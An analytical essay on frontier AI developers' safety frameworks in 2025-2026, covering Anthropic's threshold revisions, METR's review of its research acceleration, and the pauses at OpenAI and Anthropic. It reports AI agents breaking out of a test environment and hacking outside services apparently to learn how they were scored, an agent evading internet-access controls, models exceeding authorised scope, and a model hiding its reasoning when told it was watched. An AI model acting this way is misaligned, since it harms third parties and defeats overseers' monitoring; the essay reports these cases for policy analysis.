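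The new version puts the demanding standards among its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a developer should argue compellingly that its models don't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plans for itself include a roadmap of safety goals. In April 2026, it announced that it had met two that may be worthwhile but would not stop a training run: launching a set of ambitious research projects, and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

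The threshold for automated research also changed. On 10 February 2026, under the old policy, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling that out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy defined the threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress. Readers noticed that this could mean either AI capabilities improving twice as fast or researchers becoming twice as productive. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic adopted the first meaning and said it had intended this all along.

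The choice probably makes the trigger harder to meet. Researchers who work twice as fast don't usually make progress twice as fast, because they also need computing power and have to wait for experiments to finish. Even with the rewording, Anthropic later declared the threshold met in its share prospectus.

### Moving the line as a model approaches

The timing of some other changes looks worse. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that applies to its more dangerous models. The standard had exempted only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version exempted theft by any sophisticated or state-compromised insider. Anthropic called the revision minor. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, which needed that standard. Stelling and colleagues marked the company down for not justifying the change.

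In April 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 against its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that the threshold's wording, taken "at face value", described the help that this model and "many models already" give. Anthropic considered this reading too literal, found that the model did not cross the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text. It did so on 26 May, in version 3.3. The old wording may well have been bad, but Anthropic both rejected the reading that would have set off the trigger and rewrote the sentence.

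xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the cyber ones, and the final framework in August left them out. A draft doesn't bind anyone, so xAI broke no promise here either.

These cases don't prove that the companies changed their rules to let a model pass. People are also most likely to notice a badly worded threshold when they test a new model, and some revisions have added thresholds or outside checks. Requiring the companies to justify the changes to an independent body could have shown which explanation was right. Stelling and colleagues make the milder request that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, as Anthropic generally does.

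### Clauses that depend on rivals

The best-known of these clauses is in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

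The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If a rival's unprotected model will explain a dangerous procedure to anyone who asks, OpenAI's refusal stops few attackers and still annoys legitimate users. The argument is sensible for a single release, but using it repeatedly can lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen.

Suppose each developer accepts 10% more risk than the riskiest model on the market, on the grounds that 10% is marginal. After ten such releases, the riskiest model carries about 2.6 times the original risk, even though every developer has followed its rule. OpenAI's conditions should prevent it from being the first to accept more risk, but it could still do so after other developers have.

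Other companies have versions of the same idea. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 allows the company to justify a release by how little risk the release adds to what competitors have done. Meta's trigger requires that a model "uniquely" enable a threat, so it can fail to apply if a rival's model enables that threat first. Anthropic's version 2.2 said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic's version 3.4, in force from July 2026, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

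Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds to relieve this pressure. For automated research, they suggest progress at five times the trend for at least three months, which could fit the wording of all three leading companies' rules. Any company could keep a stricter trigger. But a minimum that every company can already accept will be close to the most permissive existing rule, and the doubling that Anthropic declared in 2026 would not have reached it. Their cyber minimum is stricter, since any model that completed the simulated network attack even once would meet it. For biological weapons, they conclude that nobody yet has the evidence to set a minimum. All of these thresholds would also need an oversight body to enforce them, and the companies don't share one.

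### The case for letting developers write the rules

Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping control of the trigger's text. They know their systems better than anyone else does, and rules written in advance go out of date quickly. A developer that stops alone may also just give the lead to a less careful rival, so it needs to be able to relax its rule when others won't match it.

The claim about knowledge is true of the technical part, since someone who has never tested a frontier model will probably choose a poor test. But how many deaths should count as severe depends on what the public will tolerate, and training models gives no special insight into that. Developers also get much of their technical knowledge from others. xAI identified the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon with help from outside bodies, including the American standards agency NIST and the research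 organisation RAND, and Stelling and colleagues rated the result among the most detailed published. So developers should certainly be consulted, and perhaps write the first draft, but their knowledge doesn't entitle them to make the final decision.

The argument that rules become outdated is stronger. Anthropic's original safety margin relied on predictions its methods could not make, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models now score near the maximum on one set of questions about biological threats. If a 2023 law had specified those questions, regulators would learn very little from the results today. However, the need to replace outdated tests doesn't explain why Google DeepMind removed a number from its research threshold and put nothing in its place, or why a security standard had to be narrowed a week before it applied.

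Every leading developer can argue that pausing would help a less careful rival, and at most one of them can be the most careful. The argument may still be correct in a particular case, and whether a lone pause achieves anything is a separate question. But it only supports letting a developer decide what to do once its model crosses the trigger, not letting it rewrite the trigger. A developer worried about its rivals could leave the trigger unchanged, announce that its model had crossed it, and explain why it was continuing anyway.

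Anthropic's new policy is closer to that arrangement than its old one, which is the best thing about the rewrite. Staff have a strong reason to find that a model falls just short of the line when crossing it would force their company to pause, and they can more easily admit that it has crossed when less depends on the finding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* supports the change on similar grounds, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything like Anthropic's new reports and roadmap. It notes that the reports and roadmap themselves still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

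### What an amendable rule still constrains

A developer that can rewrite its rule still has to get the change past its board, explain it to staff and put up with criticism. In the earlier example, these burdens have the same effect as losing staff. If amending the rule costs the developer $1 billion, its stopping point falls only from 3% to 2.9%, still far above society's 0.2%. But if complying means delaying a minor product and losing $500 million, the same $1 billion is enough to make the developer obey. An amendable rule can therefore govern a company's routine conduct quite well, including when it runs tests and what it publishes, and still be amended when stopping becomes expensive, which is when a slowdown rule matters most.

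According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The maximum fine per violation is one twenty-thousandth of the $20 billion that the developer in the example would lose if it stopped alone. A company that expects to violate its framework may also be able to change it first.

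It also matters which text the law applies to. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI's new governance document applies only the "relevant parts" of its approach. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If regulators can enforce only the compliance documents, a company could drop those extra practices without breaking any law.

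A waiting period would deal with the worst of this and leave developers most of the flexibility they want. Any change that loosens a rule would apply only to models whose training began after the change. A developer could still replace a bad test or correct a badly worded threshold, but it could not relax the rule for a model about to fall under it. Anthropic's security revision of May 2025, for example, would not have applied to Claude Opus 4.

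## Who decides that a trigger has been met: Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold in 2026

Even if a developer couldn't rewrite its trigger, someone would still have to decide whether the facts satisfied it. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that the speed-up in its research was below its threshold for automated research, and in November it announced that it had met the threshold. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, spent most of the time in between examining Anthropic's internal data. The public can therefore follow this decision in some detail, although Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before METR published.

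### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic recognises two ways of meeting the threshold. The first is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress. The argument in 2026 was about the acceleration, since Anthropic's models did not seem close to replacing its staff.

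To find a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the usual rate. It must compare this pace with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

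Because progress compounds, fitting two ordinary years of it into one squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double that rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic last revised the threshold's wording on 8 July 2026. The revision addressed the case where AI speeds up research dramatically but overall progress holds steady or slows because other sources of progress are running out. For example, if those other sources produced half as much as before and AI doubled what was left, the pace would stay the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since such a trend might continue without accelerating. That makes sense if the worry is runaway progress, but it means a developer could depend on AI for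 half of its progress without crossing this line, although Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems with the access and ability to sabotage its work. In the same list of changes, Anthropic conceded that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### February: the right answer on poor evidence

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model posed more than a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted this conclusion but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

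One problem was Anthropic's survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR thought that the survey had too few participants, answer options that were too coarse, and badly framed questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. More importantly, in its argument Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it.

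METR agreed with the conclusion, but probably would have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* discloses that METR also saw some material that Anthropic had not published. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the criticism.

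Measures of productivity can't settle the question either. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa examined Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming each line was as good as before, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could produce. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, that wouldn't show that the threshold had been met, because it concerns the pace of progress rather than productivity.

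### August: two versions of one estimate

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, its models had reached the top scores on its best tests of research tasks, so those tests could no longer measure how much the models were improving. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, and the rating now depended much more on estimates of the overall pace of progress.

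According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

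METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between that and a doubling is about 11 days of progress at the ordinary rate. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a factor of 1.2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

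Anthropic's policy allows it to redact a Risk Report for reasons including trade secrets, legal duties, privacy and public safety. None of these seems to justify leaving out an admission of uncertainty. Telling readers that the pace might already have doubled would not have revealed any training method, and Anthropic was already publishing an upper limit for the same number.

METR thought it only plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, and reported that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going.

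### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, together with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model. thezvi quotes METR's account of about 15 interviews with key staff, in which the most sensitive topics were off limits. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, but METR called the access unprecedented. Two Anthropic researchers gave the project a great deal of their time, and METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring the acceleration.

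The main evidence that METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret all the evidence, but most of those on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

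Nobody outside the company could have produced the same estimate. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in its technical document for Haiku 5.5, a released model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. A regulator that relied on public models would have seen only older models and a lower apparent acceleration.

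METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because respondents had given them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

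The philosopher Toby Ord explains the test scores differently. Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run than its predecessors, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he puts the acceleration at about 1.4. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls this the strongest objection she has seen (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). She also reports a reply from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that the test scores were just the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

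That reply may well be correct, and METR said that the redacted evidence made it take a doubling more seriously. But it means critics can dispute only the weaker part of the case. METR acknowledged that its report had not made the evidence transparent and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

Some checks are still possible. METR repeated its analysis using different statistical methods and tests and leaving out some models, and almost every version gave a figure of around two. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced by it. However, Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against rival companies' models than against its own past. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its rivals might have tuned their models more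 closely to the tests.

The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes about 1.6. METR also saw reasons its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

### How the wording can settle the finding

METR's estimates can be put into the threshold, but the result depends on what exactly has to double. Suppose that progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. AI's part is then 0.72, and other causes supply 0.18. (This assumes that the two parts simply add together, which is a simplification.)

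| What has to double | Value at METR's estimates | Overall pace at which it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| The overall pace, with AI a substantial cause | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| The old pace plus AI's contribution only | 1.72 | 2.25 |
| The overall pace, compared with today's pace without AI | 1.61 | 2.67 |

The bottom row compares 1.9 with 1.18, because progress would have sped up a little even without AI. Anthropic's text partly supports this reading, because the pace must be double "the rate we'd expect" without significant AI contributions. But on this reading AI would already have to be the cause of the doubling, so the separate condition about automation would add very little. Anthropic requires only that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation, which suggests that AI needn't produce all of it. The top row therefore seems to fit the policy as a whole best, but the text is loose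 enough that someone could defend any of the three readings in good faith.

All three required speeds, from 2.00 to 2.67, lie inside METR's confidence interval. A more precise measurement would help, but two people with the same data could still disagree about whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic, which wrote the threshold, also decides how to interpret it.

The policy also doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be that the pace has doubled. If METR's interval is read as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the index was growing more than twice as fast as before. That wouldn't be enough if the rule required a doubling to be more likely than not, but it would be more than enough if Anthropic had to act whenever it couldn't rule a doubling out, the approach OpenAI took with its Astra model that summer. Under that stricter approach, Anthropic would have met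 the threshold in August, when it privately thought a doubling plausible.

According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already met the threshold. But at 1.9, none of the three values in the table reaches 2. To declare the threshold met, Anthropic would have to round up, accept less than even odds, or rely on what it expected to happen next.

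### November: met by expectation

Anthropic based its finding on what it expected, and announced it to investors. Zinner compared successive versions of its share prospectus. In the original filing, of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had finished its work four days earlier. Anthropic had to review METR's report for redactions, so it presumably knew roughly what was in it.

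Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical document accompanying its newest released model, is dated 9 November. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed the second amendment to its prospectus, in which it announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

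Zinner points out that the two documents don't contradict each other, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research. Relying on forecasts also has a clear safety advantage, because a rule that waited for proof would always be somewhat late. By the time a test shows that progress has sped up, the research behind the tested model is finished, and the model may be helping to build the next one.

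But forecasts are harder to check than test scores. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating some material, including forecasts for future models. The public therefore cannot read the main evidence for the published finding.

The same forecasts would help show whether the finding came late. In August, when Anthropic's private estimate was just under double the ordinary pace, its policy already allowed it to rely on what it expected to happen. If it expected its next models to push the pace past double, it should have declared the threshold met then. If its expectations changed during the autumn, as new models came out of training, November was a reasonable time. In the nearly four months between 15 July and 10 November, a developer working at double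 speed would make nearly eight months' worth of ordinary progress.

### Whether Anthropic acted against its interest

Anthropic arguably behaved better than one would expect of a company in its position. It started the process with METR earlier in the year, well before Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, and opened records that no law required it to open. It let METR publish the view that Anthropic's Risk Report understated the acceleration. Then, days before selling shares, it declared a threshold met even though its latest released model had not clearly crossed it. If Anthropic had wanted to avoid that finding, it could have cited METR's figure of 1.9 and waited.

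It is less certain how much the finding hurt Anthropic. Some investors may have welcomed the news that its research was speeding up so much. American securities law also lets investors sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic could have faced expensive lawsuits if it had left out a risk that METR had just made public. And because Anthropic had already removed its promise to pause, it could make the finding without stopping anything. Its candour in November is therefore weak evidence of how it would judge a threshold that required it to stop.

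Anthropic's conduct in August is harder to defend. It thought it might already have doubled its pace, but it gave the public only the more reassuring part of that judgement. This difference between the public and private reports doesn't depend on any disputed forecast or on the meaning of "substantially". Anthropic may not have intended to mislead, since people who believe a number is a little below two will naturally describe it as less than two. But honest people with a stake in the answer can be expected to make this kind of error, and readers learned of it only because METR had seen both reports.

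Anthropic also controlled everything else that could settle the matter, including the data and what METR could publish. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve its Risk Reports, and both were among the seven co-founders due to sell shares in the offering. McCandlish publicly defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

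The roadmap argument is serious, because publishing the methods behind the acceleration could spread it to less careful developers. It applies much less to a forecast that leaves out the methods, such as the expected pace for the next two models. Even where secrecy is justified, the people deciding whether the threshold has been met don't have to be the ones who hold shares. Someone else could read the full evidence in confidence and decide, and METR had already read most of it.

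### What the finding set in motion

On 5 November, McCandlish responded to METR's report by promising that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy and what new security and safety steps it was taking. The finding appeared in the prospectus five days later. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

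At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on security, systematic checks of how its models behave, and better internal tests of its safeguards. It also plans an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from people or AI systems. These measures seem well suited to the danger, but none of them slows research, and the policy's text gives no deadline for them.

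Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer that reaches this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind a Risk Report, so developers must consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Outside reviewers could face the same problem. Kwa disclosed in his July note on how much Claude was speeding up Anthropic's researchers that Claude had checked the mathematics and no other person had.

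Some of Anthropic's firmer commitments, including the outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, apply only to models that it concludes have crossed the research threshold. But the November finding was based on future models and the overall pace, and Anthropic had just written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have crossed the threshold without yet having a model to which those commitments applied.

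## Who starts, limits and ends a pause

Anthropic's November 2026 finding didn't require it to stop any work. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work that year, but mostly for reasons other than reaching a threshold.

The most serious reason was an attack in July. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke out of the test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (copies of a model that act on their own) had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its own incident report.

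### What the companies stopped

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, on its latest models intended for release. It announced this on 18 August, apparently after the two weeks were over. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

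OpenAI separately restricted Astra, which took no part in the attack. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

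OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the model's safeguards good enough. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI paused again within the month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got round the controls on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved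 the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In mid-August Anthropic was still insisting that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed, in a post on its alignment and security work, that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had admitted that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

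Anthropic slowed down again in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had decided to hold itself to a higher standard of alignment and security.

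In every case in the table, the company chose the scope of the pause and kept the decision to resume.

| Pause | What set it off | What continued | Stated grounds for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week halt to some training | The Hugging Face incident, with no threshold | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, 7 August | Internal tests and the Critical threshold | Astra work that met the new security standard | Each piece of work had to meet the standard |
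| OpenAI's largest training run, held until 28 August | The incident and the Astra tests together | Smaller training runs and tests | New requirements in place |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent evading internet controls, or probes of government sites | Less capable models, work without tools | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September | Internal tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope | The report concerned its release, not its training | Left to OpenAI |
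| Anthropic's August halts | Came after its models had breached three organisations | Lower-risk training | Left to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | A decision to raise its own standard | Product releases | Better security and alignment, as Anthropic judges them |

Only the restrictions of 7 August clearly began with a trigger written in advance. Three of the seven pauses came after incidents, and OpenAI's largest run stayed on hold because of both an incident and the Astra tests. OpenAI had promised in general terms to slow or stop if it found that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, and it later described the two-week halt as keeping that promise. But the promise contains no threshold, so OpenAI decides when it applies.

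The Astra case is good evidence for written triggers. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, more than three weeks before it confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, and under a rule it could have interpreted more leniently. However, Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical, so the models that attacked Hugging Face were all below the highest threshold. That threshold was based on capability, whereas the damage in July came from less capable models in a badly contained test. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework, and that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

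Companies also held things back when no rule required it. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June, although it released a preview in April. Its policy had no threshold for hacking at the time. The six-week delay didn't follow from Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month, but Anthropic didn't declare that threshold met until 10 November.

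### What the pauses cost

These decisions count against the claim that developers never stop themselves. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, though the figure varied a lot. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

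Amodei claims more generally that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this for some decisions but not others, and adds that circumstances sometimes left Anthropic no choice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was harsher about Anthropic's call in June for the world to have the option of a pause, which he dismissed in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* as "cost-free" rhetoric timed for the share offering. That description fits the June proposal, which didn't require Anthropic to do anything, but not the delay that Anthropic chose in the autumn.

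The delay may still have cost Anthropic little. It released two new models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches, which reports the rise, cautions that a stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares. OpenAI's customers also kept their products throughout the August pauses.

Under the stopping-point model, a company might pause for a few weeks and still refuse to stop. In that example, stopping alone costs the developer $30 billion, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than three percentage points. If a short pause costs $1 billion, the developer will pause whenever doing so lowers the chance by more than a tenth of a percentage point. After an incident that exposes an obvious gap in security, a few weeks of repairs could easily lower it by that much. The pauses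 of 2026 are therefore good evidence that developers will pause to fix a problem they know how to fix, but little evidence of what a developer would do if it had no fix and faced losing its place in the race.

### Who judged that it was safe to resume

Hahn, of the National University of Singapore, notes in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that Anthropic's own June report required a credible pause to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Hahn objects that Anthropic then proposed a global pause without specifying any of these, and argues that a pause with no exit criteria is "merely a deferral".

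OpenAI's rule for very small stoppages does specify all three. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue.

OpenAI also promised to gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding with its largest training run, but its August announcement didn't specify how much would be enough. The company restarted the run on 28 August and published its fuller account four days later, so outsiders could argue that the evidence was too weak only after the run had restarted. OpenAI's stated condition for ending the September pause, its own confidence in its additional safeguards, was even vaguer. It gave outsiders no way to test whether a restart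 was premature or justified.

OpenAI had fairly detailed evidence for releasing Astra. It set up tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. With its usual safeguards removed, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, was describing the safety tests in general, so its figure may not apply to these ones. It also reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

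OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had other defences, including monitoring that stops suspicious activity and limits on who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Testers who can't establish that a model is safe haven't shown that it is dangerous. But OpenAI decided what to do about that uncertainty, and it had a product to launch. Three days after the release, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him among several insiders who wanted someone outside the companies to impose restraint.

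None of these accounts describes an outsider setting the scope of a pause or approving its end. The closest example of outside involvement is a White House official's statement to Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. OpenAI wrote in August that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. The federal government might not have wanted that role. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't.

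Anthropic's delay is even harder to check from outside. According to Tech Trenches, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blog still argues that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But large technical projects often run late for ordinary reasons, so an outsider would need to have seen the plan beforehand to know how much of the six weeks Anthropic gave up for safety.

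The same difficulty applies to a smaller restriction that Anthropic announced with the delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

### Should one company stop alone?

All of these pauses were limited. In the autumn of 2026, writers on AI safety argued about whether a company should go much further and stop on its own. Anthropic had warned in June that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It had already used the same reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause.

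Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, favours a pause that everyone joins. His *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imaginary dialogue in which a supporter proposes that America and China stop together, and an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America stood still. In March 2026, his *Open Thread 424* called it reasonable for protesters to ask each lab to promise to stop if all the others did, though he thought the request very unlikely to succeed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had informally agreed to something like this in principle, and Anthropic had expressed interest without committing itself.

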